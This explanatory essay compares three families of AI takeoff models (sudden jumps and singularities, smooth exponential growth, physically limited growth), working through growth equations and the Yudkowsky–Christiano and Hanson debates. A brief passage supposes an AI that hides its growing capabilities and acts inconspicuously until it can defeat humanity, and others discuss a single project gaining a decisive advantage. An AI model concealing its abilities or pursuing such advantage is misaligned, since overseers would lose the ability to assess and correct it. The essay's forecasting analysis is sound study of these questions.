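# Three models of AI takeoff (sudden jump, smooth exponential growth and physically limited growth) compared on the evidence

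## What a takeoff model claims, and how the three families differ

Artificial intelligence (AI) takeoff is the period in which AI capability goes from roughly human level in research to far above it. A takeoff model is a set of assumptions, usually with some mathematics, about how fast capability rises in that period and what drives the rise. *Takeoff*, a chapter of the French safety centre CeSIA's textbook, explains that takeoff speed concerns what happens after advanced AI arrives. It is therefore a separate question from AI timelines, which concern the date of arrival. Takeoff speed matters mainly because it determines how long governments and safety researchers would have to notice and correct a problem in one generation of systems before the next.

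Most takeoff models rest on recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build more capable AI. The philosopher Toby Ord uses the term broadly in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). His definition applies whether humans still do nearly all the work or AI does all of it, and whether the gains soon fizzle out or keep growing. In this sense the process has already begun, because AI systems have found better optimisation algorithms for training neural networks and more efficient ways to multiply matrices, and they help to write the code for new AI systems. The dispute is about how far and how fast this process goes once humans stop being the main source of research effort.

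### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of these activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

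Strictly, Good's premises imply only one improved machine. As Ord points out, an explosion requires the step to repeat, with each improved machine designing a better one. The premises also don't specify how large each improvement is or how long it takes. If each machine added half as much capability as the one before it, even an endless sequence would add up to only twice the first gain. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that takeoff will be abrupt, therefore treats Good's argument as a question about returns. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he asks about the growth rates of "cognitive reinvestment", meaning what a system gains by using its present intelligence to improve itself.

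Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* expresses the same issue as a ratio, which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* sets out. The rate at which a system's intelligence changes equals the effort going into improving it ("optimization power") divided by the difficulty of improving it ("recalcitrance"). Crossover is Bostrom's term for the point beyond which most of the effort comes from the system itself. After crossover, each gain in intelligence also increases the effort available for the next. He expected the difficulty to fall, or at least not rise much, around human level, so he thought a takeoff of minutes to years was more likely than one of decades.

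The guide finds that case weak and uses Google to show how far an ordinary organisation is from crossover. If Google made its search engine 10% faster to use, and its own staff spent perhaps 0.5% of their working hours searching, the company would save 0.05% of its work time and make its next improvement 1.0005 times as fast. That feedback loop is far too weak to matter. The economist Robin Hanson has similarly asked why the explosion argument should not apply equally to other tools that people use to make better tools. Good's argument makes a feedback loop plausible but does not establish its strength, which is an empirical question.

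### Four questions under two words

Writers on takeoff tend to describe it as "slow" or "fast", but these words cover at least four separate questions: whether there is a jump, whether the growth rate rises, whether the model contains a singularity, and how long the process takes in calendar time.

Katja Grace's work at AI Impacts, a group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, defines a jump, or discontinuity, as a single advance worth many years of progress at the previous rate. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) measures the size of a jump by that number of years. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work.) The group considers large jumps extremely rare across all technologies and knows of no compelling argument for expecting one in AI, though it calls the question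 open.

Growth at a constant percentage a year is exponential, and if the percentage itself keeps rising, the growth is super-exponential. A finite-time singularity is a stronger claim. It means that the modelled quantity passes every finite value by some fixed date, so its graph has a vertical asymptote. Super-exponential growth does not have to produce a singularity. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the month after, and so on. Its growth rate rises forever, but the measure is still finite on every date.

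Bostrom classified takeoffs by calendar duration. He measured the time from a roughly human-level system to one vastly more capable than all of humanity together, and called the takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes to days. CeSIA's chapter uses "slow" for gradual improvement over months or years, which is Bostrom's moderate case. It then describes fast takeoff mathematically, as super-exponential or hyperbolic growth. This describes how the growth rate changes, which doesn't determine the duration, because a process with a rising growth rate can still take a century.

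Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year, and fast otherwise. This test compares successive doublings and sets no limit on how soon they come. Even a slow takeoff by this definition would be the fastest economic change on record; CeSIA reports that Christiano compares it to an Industrial Revolution running 10 to 100 times faster. The survey *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* uses "no takeoff" for the view that world output will never double within a year.

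That survey also inverts Grace's definition, calling a takeoff "continuous" if it is roughly in line with what people would have expected from past progress. The survey concedes two difficulties with this definition, the first being that a continuous curve can be extremely steep. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* gives the example of Mount Everest, whose face is continuous but steep. The essay discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which takeoff is fast but doesn't require a jump. In the model, AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and significantly superhuman systems follow within another year.

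The other difficulty is that the progress we expect depends on which past trend we extend. Someone in 1800 who projected the previous century's progress forward would have badly underestimated the next century's. According to *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress*, world output over the last 10,000 years fits a hyperbola, a curve whose growth rate rises as it goes. The same acceleration would look like a large break to someone extending the last few decades, but not to someone extending the hyperbola. AI Impacts says it uses judgement to decide how to extrapolate.

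### One loop, three curves

In a simple example, each pass through a feedback loop doubles research capacity (the amount of research the AI workforce can do in a given time), and the first doubling takes two years. Three different assumptions about the later doublings produce three different curves.

- (a) Steady: every doubling takes two years.
- (b) Halving: each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so two years, then one, then six months, then three, without end.
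- (c) Floored: as in the halving curve, except that no doubling ever takes less than three months.

The halving curve comes from a 1985 model by Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of machine learning theory, which Ord retells. Solomonoff imagined AIs doing the work that doubles computing speed. Each doubling makes the AIs run twice as fast, so the next one takes half the time. The floor in the third curve represents the minimum time one pass of this loop takes in practice, such as the time needed to train a new model.

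With capacity at the start set to 1, and with growth spread evenly within each doubling, the curves run as follows.

| Time since start | (a) Steady | (b) Halving | (c) Floored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 years | 2.8 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 years | 3.4 | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 years | 3.7 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 years | 4 | no finite value | 32 |
| 5 years | 5.7 | no finite value | 512 |

The three curves are identical for the first two years, so an observer could not tell which one the world is on, however exactly they measured research capacity. The steady curve then separates from the others. The halving and floored curves stay together until year 3.75, three months before the halving curve reaches infinity. By then an observer has recorded four doublings, each at least as quick as the model with a singularity requires, but this record is equally good evidence for a model without one. The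 fifth doubling distinguishes the two, taking six and a half weeks on the halving curve and three months on the floored curve.

The floored curve's growth rate rises at first, as the halving curve's does, from 41% a year to 100% and then 300%. From year 3.5 it stays at 1,500% a year, which makes the curve an ordinary but very steep exponential.

Applying the usual labels to these curves gives odd results. Suppose we measure Bostrom's takeoff duration as the time research capacity takes to grow a thousandfold. The steady curve needs 20 years, which makes it slow. The floored curve needs five and a quarter. The halving curve gets there about a day and a half before the end of year 4, so it counts as a moderate takeoff if the clock starts at year 0, even though it has a singularity. If the clock starts at year 3.75, the remaining growth takes under three months. Christiano's test gives a stranger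 result, because it would classify the halving curve as slow despite its vertical asymptote at year 4. If world output followed that curve after a long spell of slow growth, it would double over the four years ending at year 2, before its first doubling within a single year, between years 2 and 3.

None of the three curves contains a jump, but one can be added to any of them as a separate assumption. Suppose a single discovery quadruples research capacity overnight at the end of year 1, and the steady curve then continues to double every two years. The discovery equals four years of progress at the old rate, which is a discontinuity by Grace's measure. But the curve grows at the same percentage rate after the discovery as before, and it never reaches a singularity.

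The duration of a takeoff can also change without its shape changing. Ord notes that if AI only made research run ten times as fast along its existing path, each year would bring as much progress as humans alone would make in a decade. He thinks this speedup by itself would introduce many of the dangers people associate with an explosion.

### The three families

Takeoff models fall into three families. Singular-discontinuity models predict a sudden jump in capability, or growth that would reach infinity at a finite date. Smooth-exponential models predict that capability will grow without jumps, at a steady or gradually rising percentage rate. In physics-grounded models, elapsed time, chips, energy or experiments limit how fast or how far capability can grow. Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, used an early version of this last idea to object to fast takeoff. He argued that speeding up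 thought cannot speed up progress very much, because progress is soon held up by slower processes.

These families are grouped for convenience, and several models belong to more than one. Solomonoff's model has a singularity, but hardware speed drives it. Davidson's path is smooth, and it depends on how much computing power investors pay for. Ord describes a sequence of phases: exponential growth at human speed, super-exponential growth as machines take over the work, a faster exponential once the loop can get no shorter, and finally a plateau. The singular-discontinuity family also includes both jumps and singularities, which are different mathematical objects, and a person can accept one without the other. In both cases, the growth rate of recent years becomes a very poor guide within a short time.

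A model describes what would happen if certain conditions held. It is not a forecast, because its builder may doubt that those conditions will hold. In a July 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, Ord said that recursive self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, although he does not rule one out.

The families make different predictions about observable events, including the warning signs before AGI. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* summarises a September 2021 debate in which Christiano and Yudkowsky gave contrasting views of these signs. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded.) On Christiano's gradualist account, AI has already had a major impact on society by the time AGI arrives, and the economy has been growing extremely fast for several years. On Yudkowsky's account, the abrupt change comes with AGI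 itself, and the years before it may look fairly ordinary.

The models also differ on what happens when hardware is fixed. In the economic models that Ord reviews, AI research labour equals computing power multiplied by software efficiency. Better software therefore adds research labour even without new chips, and that labour can in principle improve the software further. Whether this loop speeds up or dies away depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. A physics-grounded model adds that researchers, human or artificial, need chips to run experiments, so surplus researchers end up waiting for results.

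Ord is unsure whether anyone in the field believes that a real quantity will reach infinity in finite time. People who use singular models generally expect these to stop matching reality before that point, and claim only that the models fit a substantial part of the path better than an exponential does.

| | Singular-discontinuity | Smooth-exponential | Physics-grounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public trends | With a jump, an ordinary trend and then a break that earlier data do not show. With a singularity, doubling times that keep shrinking and never reach a floor | Points close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, or bending gently upward | Doubling times that may shrink for a time, then settle at a minimum or lengthen |
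| Warning signs | Few before a jump. Before a singularity, acceleration that crowds most of the gain into the final stretch | Weaker systems visibly change research and the economy before the strongest ones arrive | Shortages of chips, power or experiment time; research labour grows much faster than results |
| If hardware stays fixed | Software improvements alone can keep the loop accelerating | Growth continues at a lower rate, or fades if ideas get harder to find | Growth slows early, because training runs and experiments need the missing hardware |
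| How growth ends | The model fails at some point before its own singularity; a jump by itself implies nothing about the end | The simple model has no end; in practice the curve flattens into an S-shape | The growth rate reaches its limit first, and the level of capability flattens later |

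## Theory of sudden jumps and finite-time singularities

A finite-time singularity requires a feedback loop that strengthens as capability rises, though the growth curve leading up to it can be smooth. A sudden jump can happen without any such feedback, but it requires a threshold or a discovery.

### The growth equation

The simplest model with a singularity is a single equation:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is capability, or software efficiency, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. The constant k sets the overall pace, and the growth exponent p sets how much the present level of A helps with the next improvement. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, kA^(p − 1). If p is 1, this rate is always k, and growth is exponential. As A rises, the rate falls if p is below 1 and rises if p is above 1.

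To solve the equation, collect the A terms on one side and integrate, starting from A = 1 at time zero. For any p other than 1, the result is:

A(t) = [1 − (p − 1)kt]^(−1/(p − 1))

When p is above 1, the bracket shrinks to zero at time 1/((p − 1)k), and A passes every finite value before then. With k at 0.5 a year, this happens after 10 years if p is 1.2, after 2 years if p is 2, and never if p is 1.

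| Years since start | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.2 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 2 |
| 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 20 |
| 5 | 5.1 | 12 | 32 | no finite value |
| 9 | 11 | 90 | 100,000 | no finite value |
| 9.9 | 12 | 141 | 10 billion | no finite value |

When p is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, which is the continuous form of the halving curve in the earlier example. When p is 1.2, the first doubling takes 1.3 years and each later one takes 13% less time than the last. Growth accelerates much more gently, but the doubling times still add up to a finite total. The acceleration is also hard to detect early, because after a year this curve is only about 3% above the exponential.

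The roboticist Hans Moravec was surprised that an exponent of 2 was enough to produce a singularity. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), he then showed that any exponent above 1 is enough. When k is 1, the singularity occurs at 10 time units with an exponent of 1.1 and at 100 with an exponent of 1.01. It occurs later as the exponent approaches 1, and does not occur at all when the exponent is exactly 1.

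Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, treat the equation as a bound, so the result can hold even if real growth doesn't follow it exactly. If capability always grows at least as fast as the equation with p above 1, the formula gives the latest possible date of the singularity. If the feedback is never stronger than proportional and k stays bounded, there is no singularity.

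### Solomonoff and Moravec on computers that improve computers

The model in Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, has more parts than the retelling in which each doubling of computing speed halves the wait for the next. It begins when a machine first reaches roughly human problem-solving ability in fields such as mathematics and science. From then on, the computer science community consists of a fixed number of humans and a growing number of machines. Let c be the size of this community, set to 1 at the start, x the computing power that a dollar buys, and R the rate of spending on AI:

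dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = ac

The first equation describes money buying artificial researchers. In the second, the percentage rate at which computing gets cheaper is proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff set a at 0.173 so that a community of constant size would double computing power per dollar every four years, the pace he assumed for his own time. Together the equations give:

dc/dt = a(c² − 1)/2 + R

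Once c is large, the squared term dominates and growth has an exponent of 2. An R of 1 means that a year's spending, at the starting price, buys as much research capacity as the whole human community has. Solomonoff calculated that c would then become infinite after 4.62 years. With a tenth of that spending it would take 11.11 years, and with a hundredth, 21.51. An exact solution gives about a tenth of a year less in each case. Cutting the budget by 99% therefore lengthens the wait less than fivefold, because most of the growth comes from computing getting cheaper.

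He considered the middle case realistic for a budget of 10 million dollars a year. In that case the community takes nearly ten years to grow tenfold and about one more year to grow tenfold again. The singularity follows about six weeks later.

Solomonoff himself pointed out the weakest assumption, that computing would keep getting cheaper. It had done so only because radically new technologies kept arriving, from vacuum tubes to large-scale integrated circuits. For technologies not yet discovered, he wrote, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past". His second equation also assumes that twice as many researchers always make progress twice as fast, however much they have already discovered.

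In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) left out money and linked computer speed directly to knowledge. He first assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies speed by a constant factor. For example, a better sorting algorithm, a better chip layout and a denser circuit multiply one another's benefits. If a constant number of humans do the research, knowledge grows linearly and speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers do the research, knowledge grows in proportion to their speed and the model has a singularity. If humans and computers both do the research, speed follows Moore's law at first, then grows faster until it reaches a singularity.

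Moravec thought the multiplying assumption "surely too optimistic", since new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, so he weakened it. If the speed of each computer and the number of computers each rise in proportion to knowledge, total computing power rises as the square of knowledge, and the model still produces a singularity. If total computing power is only proportional to knowledge, growth is exponential. In 1999 he could not work out what happened between these two cases. In a 2003 note he filled the gap with the result for exponents slightly above 1 and also explored the boundary. If x grows at the rate x(1 + log x), the result is a double exponential, which has an ever-rising growth rate but no singularity. If the logarithm is squared, the singularity returns.

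In a discussion with Moravec reported by Sandberg (2009) in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil objected to singular models, arguing that an exponent above 1 was hard to justify in theory. Doubling the number of internet users doubles the number of people served, he said, but doesn't double the internet's value to each of them. He thought the value to each user grew only as the logarithm of the network's size. By this reasoning, total value grows as n log n, which is enough for a double exponential but not for a singularity.

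Kurzweil's own growth model avoids a singularity less convincingly, by assuming that the resources available for computing grow at a fixed exponential rate regardless of what happens to knowledge. Sandberg saw no reason for this assumption, because a richer and better-informed economy would presumably buy more computers. Any such feedback would produce a singularity in Kurzweil's equations.

### The modern version from Jones's growth model

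In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published a growth model that allows for both duplicated effort and increasingly difficult research. Recent work on AI takeoff builds on it, as Ord explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Its central equation is:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1 − β)

A is now the stock of technology, L is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, measures how much effort researchers duplicate. If λ is 0.7, doubling L raises research output by only 62%. The exponent β, which is above zero, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and L is constant, quadrupling A halves its percentage growth rate.

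With constant labour, p is 1 − β, which is below 1, so the model rules out a singularity and even steady exponential growth. In Jones's account, technology has grown exponentially because the population that produces it has grown.

AI changes this. If AI does all the research, and A measures the efficiency of its software, then L equals the stock of computing power, C, times A. Putting CA in place of L gives:

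dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

The growth exponent is therefore p = 1 + λ − β, and the model has a singularity when λ is greater than β, meaning that the extra labour supplied by better software outweighs the growing difficulty of improving it. With λ at 0.7 and β at 0.5, p is 1.2, as in the ten-year curve in the table. With β at 0.9, p is 0.8 and the percentage growth rate falls over time.

Computing power affects growth only through the constant k, which equals δC^λ. If λ is 0.7, doubling the initial number of chips would bring a singularity forward from year 10 to about year 6. It would not create a singularity in a model where λ is below β.

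The symbol r has two meanings in this literature that are easy to confuse. Ord uses it for the exponent called p here, while the researchers Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use it for the ratio λ/β, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. With r in Eth and Davidson's sense, p equals 1 + β(r − 1), so p is above 1 exactly when r is. An r of 1.4 gives a p of 1.2 if β is 0.5, but only 1.04 if β is 0.1. With k at 0.5 a year, the singularity occurs after 10 years in the first case and 50 years in the second. An r above 1 therefore means that the loop speeds up, but it doesn't determine how soon the singularity occurs.

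Ord notes that this models only a labour explosion, in which better software lets the same chips run more artificial researchers, but not more intelligent ones. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on becoming more intelligent. A separate problem is that the equation makes every improvement available for research immediately. The singularity disappears if each pass of the loop takes some minimum time.

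### What users of singular models concede

Solomonoff thought infinity was "a bit high" for the size of his community of researchers, but he considered growth by a factor of at least 100 very likely. He based his discussion of social effects on that figure.

Some growth economists have gone further and excluded every exponent above 1 because infinity is impossible. They also excluded exponents below 1, which imply that knowledge was zero at some date in the past, leaving only exponential growth. Sandberg objects that this test requires a highly simplified model to hold for all time. Newton's theory of gravity also contains singularities, and physicists treat them as limits of the theory. He would judge a growth model by how well it fits observed growth.

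Even if A never becomes infinite, these models still predict growth much faster than exponential. Suppose the curve with an exponent of 1.2 fits well until six months before its singularity and then fails completely. By that point A has grown by a factor of 3.2 million, whereas an exponential with the same starting rate has grown by a factor of about 116.

Infinity can also come from the choice of measure. Ord considers a system whose average time between mistakes goes to infinity. This only requires the proportion of answers it gets right to reach 100%, which is physically possible. Such a system would be perfectly reliable at those tasks but might still be worse than a person at others.

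A claim that covers only a finite range is harder to test. Jafari and colleagues propose estimating p from records of computing, power use and test scores, by measuring how much faster a system improves when its capability rises by a given percentage. A value above 1 would suggest a risk of runaway growth. Ord accepts such measurements as evidence but thinks they cannot settle the question, because returns may be different beyond the measured range. His objection is sound, because extrapolating a measured exponent to the singularity assumes that it stays above 1, and diminishing returns might appear at any point before then.

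### Yudkowsky's case for a jump

The growth equation describes a loop that is already running, while Yudkowsky's argument for an abrupt takeoff is largely about how the loop starts. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) illustrates a threshold with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron could split a uranium atom and release more neutrons. While each neutron led to fewer than one new neutron on average, the neutron level always levelled off. When Fermi withdrew a control rod far enough to raise the average to 1.0006, the level doubled every two minutes until he shut the reaction down.

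The doubling was this slow because 0.6% of the neutrons came from fission products that took time to decay. If the average had been 1.0006 without counting these late neutrons, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The two cases differ by less than 1% in one quantity, and nobody could have foreseen the effect of that difference by extending the graph of past neutron levels. Fermi knew where the threshold was because he understood the physics. No comparable theory exists for AI, and Yudkowsky says he isn't arguing that intelligence must behave like uranium.

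Yudkowsky's argument for a threshold in cognitive ability starts from natural selection, which applied fairly steady pressure to our ancestors and, on his reading of human evolution, produced steady or slightly accelerating gains in intelligence. He then considers what happens when the pressure comes from the mind itself. A mind too weak to find worthwhile improvements stops improving, while a stronger one finds some, becomes better at finding the next, and improves at an accelerating rate. Yudkowsky calls this a "bottleneck or breakthrough" dichotomy. Minds in the border region between the two improve themselves slowly and steadily, but he thinks this region need not be wide and that any mind within it is already moving towards explosive improvement.

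An AI might cross the threshold through a basic discovery that lets it understand and redesign much more of its own thinking. Yudkowsky also allows for cruder triggers, such as a wealthy backer using an unprecedented amount of computing power to run algorithms that scale tolerably well. If one missing discovery is the obstacle, past progress is a poor guide to systems that have it, because that progress comes from systems that lacked it.

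Yudkowsky assumes that the AI can then make large gains quickly by using its existing computers better or renting more, without waiting for a new chip factory. He compares an investment that returns a hundredfold in a year with one that returns 0.1% in an hour. The second investment grows more than 6,000-fold in a year if the AI can keep reinvesting the gains, so a self-improving AI would choose quick changes to its code over slow changes to its hardware. He accepts that improvements to the code eventually reach a ceiling, but in his scenario the AI is by then capable enough to invent new physical technology.

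He also sees no reason why improvement would suddenly get harder just above the human level. People write programs with brains that evolved for making bows and arrows, and he thinks such brains must be far from the best possible design.

These arguments make the idea of a jump coherent, but they don't show that a jump is likely. The conclusion depends on the border region being narrow, which Yudkowsky asserts without giving an estimate. He also says that the time between the start of sustained self-improvement and superintelligence might be months or years, or days or seconds.

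### Replies from Christiano and Hanson

Christiano expects a more gradual transition. In a passage quoted in the essay *Modelling Continuous Progress*, he accepts that powerful AI will lead to runaway growth. But he expects AI that slightly accelerates AI development to come first, followed by AI that significantly accelerates it, and only then AI that radically accelerates it. Each stage would show up in the growth rate before the next arrived. He can therefore agree with Yudkowsky that growth will eventually be explosive while disagreeing about how it starts.

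Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about locality, or whether one project could leave the rest of the world behind. As Yudkowsky describes it, Hanson expects AI systems to become similar enough to trade improvements, so that the AI economy speeds up as a whole and each system contributes only a small part of the progress. Yudkowsky expects designs to be too different to share much and projects to keep their best ideas secret. In the extreme version of his scenario, a lead of seven days grows into a decisive advantage. But he came to find Hanson's scenario more plausible because open-source chess programs had improved faster as a result of their developers sharing algorithms.

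Locality doesn't strictly depend on a jump. If growth is steep enough, a few months' lead can put one project far ahead even on a smooth curve. In the discussion below *Modelling Continuous Progress*, its author calls this a "practical discontinuity", in which one project seems to the outside world to advance suddenly and without warning.

### Bostrom's ratio and a simulated onset

Bostrom's ratio, optimization power divided by recalcitrance, makes it possible to compare these positions in one model. *Modelling Continuous Progress* assumes that people have applied a roughly constant effort, c, and that intelligence, I, has grown exponentially in response. Recalcitrance must then have fallen in proportion to 1/I. Once the system adds its own intelligence to the effort, the equation becomes:

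dI/dt = (c + I) × I

As I grows, the squared term dominates and the exponent approaches 2. If c and I both start at 1, the singularity comes after 0.69 time units. Outside effort alone would only have doubled I in that time. This corresponds to Jones's model with λ = 1 and β = 0, where no effort is duplicated and ideas do not get harder to find.

The explosive result depends heavily on the assumption that past effort was constant. If effort had instead grown in proportion to intelligence, the same history would imply a constant recalcitrance, and the equation would be dI/dt = c + I, which gives an ordinary exponential. The explosive result therefore comes from the assumption about how recalcitrance changes, not from Bostrom's ratio, which is only a way of organising the question.

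In the simple version of the model, the system's own contribution switches on all at once when the system reaches AGI. *Modelling Continuous Progress* simulates a gradual rise by multiplying that contribution by a usable share, which goes from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve centred on the AGI level. A parameter d sets the curve's steepness, and an infinite d restores the sudden switch. A second parameter, s, sets how powerful self-improvement is once it is running.

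A gradual onset makes growth depart from its old trend earlier, so AGI also arrives earlier. In one comparison, AGI arrives at time 1.5 with d at 0.5, but only after time 2 with the sudden switch. The essay also translates a pair of runs into economic terms, using a present doubling time of about 23 years for world output. With a gradual onset, output doubles in nine years, then in four, then in about one. With a sudden onset, it doubles twice at the old pace, and the next doubling takes about a year. The model's parameters are not estimates, and the essay calls applying the model to the real economy "irresponsible". The runs do show that the same final growth can come with or without intermediate doublings as a warning.

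A continuous onset can look like a jump if it is sharp enough. With the settings from the economic example and d = 10, the usable share rises from 10% to 90% in less than ten months. An economist with annual statistics would see slow growth one year and explosive growth the next, even though the underlying curve is continuous.

Suddenness and speed are still separate settings. With s at 0.1, the simulated takeoff is much slower even when self-improvement begins abruptly.

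Steady progress can look like a jump even without feedback. Sandberg attributes to Yudkowsky the idea that machine intelligence might rise at a constant rate from a very low level and pass quickly through the narrow range of human intelligence. People are good at telling a dull person from a brilliant one but poor at telling a lizard's abilities from a mouse's, so they would notice little change for decades and then see machines overtake the whole human range in a short time. An apparent jump may therefore result from how people judge intelligence rather than from a change in the rate of progress.

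## Theory of smooth exponential growth

In the simplest smooth model, technology improves by the same percentage every year. This requires two opposing effects to cancel. Ideas get harder to find as technology advances, which lowers the growth rate, while a growing research effort raises it. In Jones's model the effects cancel when:

growth rate of technology = r × growth rate of research effort

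Here r is again the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Davidson, who published his takeoff model in a 2023 report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, put r at about 1.25 for AI software, using spending estimates he called shaky. If cumulative spending on software research grows by 25% a year (continuously compounded, like the other rates here), software efficiency grows by 31% a year and doubles every 2.2 years. If annual spending then stopped rising, the next three doublings would take three, five and nine years. A straight line on a logarithmic chart can therefore depend on a research budget that keeps growing.

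A steady exponential is still possible after AI takes over all the research. Research labour then equals computing power times software efficiency, so its growth rate is the sum of theirs. For r below 1, putting this sum into the equation gives:

growth rate of software = growth rate of computing power × r/(1 − r)

Suppose computing power grows by 40% a year. If r is 0.5, software growth also settles at 40% a year. If r is 0.9, it settles at 360% a year, which is still exponential growth but with a doubling every 2.3 months. If r is 1 or more and computing power keeps growing, software growth keeps accelerating and never settles at a steady rate.

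### Christiano's argument from slightly worse systems

These equations assume that progress is smooth. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that this is likely because a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the technology itself, so someone will probably build the worse version first. If the final system is incredibly intelligent AI, the slightly worse version would already transform the world, with economic growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great. The same reasoning applies to the system before that one, so AI's effects should build up over a series of weaker systems.

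The argument depends on many people trying to build such systems. Christiano argues that if a project can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier someone could almost certainly have profited by raising half as much to train an AI that merely transformed it. He accepts that a single project can leap ahead in a neglected field, as he thinks DeepMind did with its Go program AlphaGo, when a large laboratory took on a problem previously left to individual programmers. He expects such leaps to be rare once an industry spends hundreds of billions of dollars, because competitors will already have made the easy improvements.

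He applies the same reasoning to self-improvement. If one system could improve itself to superintelligence in a day, an earlier system could have done it in a month, so the takeoff would have started with the earlier system.

Christiano turns this argument into a prediction with his test for a slow takeoff, which is that world output completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling. World output now doubles about every 25 years, growing a little under 3% a year. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, and a one-year doubling requires 100%. In a slow takeoff, growth therefore can't go from 3% to 100% without several years of very rapid growth in between. Christiano also expects an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo looked for past exceptions to this kind of pattern and found a possible one in the start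 of agriculture.

### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky doubts that a technology with most of the ideas behind a breakthrough has most of its effect. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports his example of Bitcoin, which had no predecessor with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. Likewise, the Wright brothers built the first aeroplane that flew at all, rather than enlarging one that already flew a little.

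Yudkowsky also thinks investors can overlook the approach that leads to AGI, because its value might not be apparent until someone makes it work. He thinks few people may have pursued that approach seriously since a prototype two years earlier. In that case, nobody would have built the slightly worse version that Christiano's argument requires.

Smooth technical progress might also not show up in world output. Regulators can take years to approve a self-driving car, and AI capability keeps rising while they deliberate. An AI might also hide its abilities. In the essay's example, an AI has an IQ of 200 that doubles every six months, and it needs an IQ of 800 to defeat humanity. Its best strategy is to do nothing conspicuous for a year. By Christiano's test, this would count as a fast takeoff even though the AI's capability had followed a smooth exponential.

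Yudkowsky's main example of a threshold is the difference between chimpanzees and humans, who have similar brains but very different effects on the world. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so simple changes that would have made them much better at both could go unused, whereas AI companies are looking for whatever makes their systems more useful. A participant in the online discussion *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?* replied that developers might also optimise for the wrong thing. This weakens Christiano's answer without refuting it, because his answer then depends on how thoroughly a well-funded industry searches for improvements. Competition makes a large, cheap and obvious improvement unlikely to remain unused, but companies could more easily miss one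 that nobody recognises as valuable.

### Hanson's argument from many small innovations

Like Yudkowsky, Hanson expects rapid change once AI can replace most human workers, but he argues against a takeoff led by a single project. In his view, one team could leap far ahead only if AI progress were unusually "lumpy", with much of the value coming from a few large advances. In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, he writes that research on innovation generally finds that most of the value comes from many small advances.

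Hanson thinks big ideas usually need many small supporting ideas before they work. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in September 2019, he gives the example of locomotives. The performance of the best locomotive improved fairly smoothly over time, and even the largest jumps made up only a small part of the total improvement. He accepts that AlphaGo was a jump, but thinks it was no larger than others in the previous 70 years of computing.

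Hanson also proposed testing his view with citation data. Dividing each paper's citations by the average for its field and year gives nearly the same distribution in most disciplines. If progress in machine learning were unusually lumpy, its citations should therefore be unusually unequal, and he predicted that they would not be. He conceded that the test could miss real differences if citations reflect an advance's rank within its field rather than its absolute size, because a field with one enormous breakthrough would then have the same citation pattern as any other.

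Another objection, from a reader's comment below Hanson's post, is that many small improvements went into the first nuclear bomb, and each by itself added nothing to the explosive yield. Together they raised it from zero to about 22 kilotons of TNT. Small innovations can therefore produce a sudden change in what a technology does even if they are widely shared, although sharing would reduce one team's lead over the others.

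Hanson's argument is also compatible with fast growth. As quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he thinks the world economy's doubling time has been relatively steady because each innovation is tiny compared with the whole economy. But he expects that, if the pattern of past growth eras continues, the economy will go through a transition of about a decade within the next few centuries, after which it may double every few months.

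In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), Hanson put the chance of the disaster scenario he associates with Yudkowsky at much less than 1%. In that scenario, an AI improves itself by a new method that is far faster than earlier ones and works across many tasks. The AI also becomes an independent agent, and its goals change radically. Because the estimate covers all of these events together, it would be too low as an estimate for rapid self-improvement alone.

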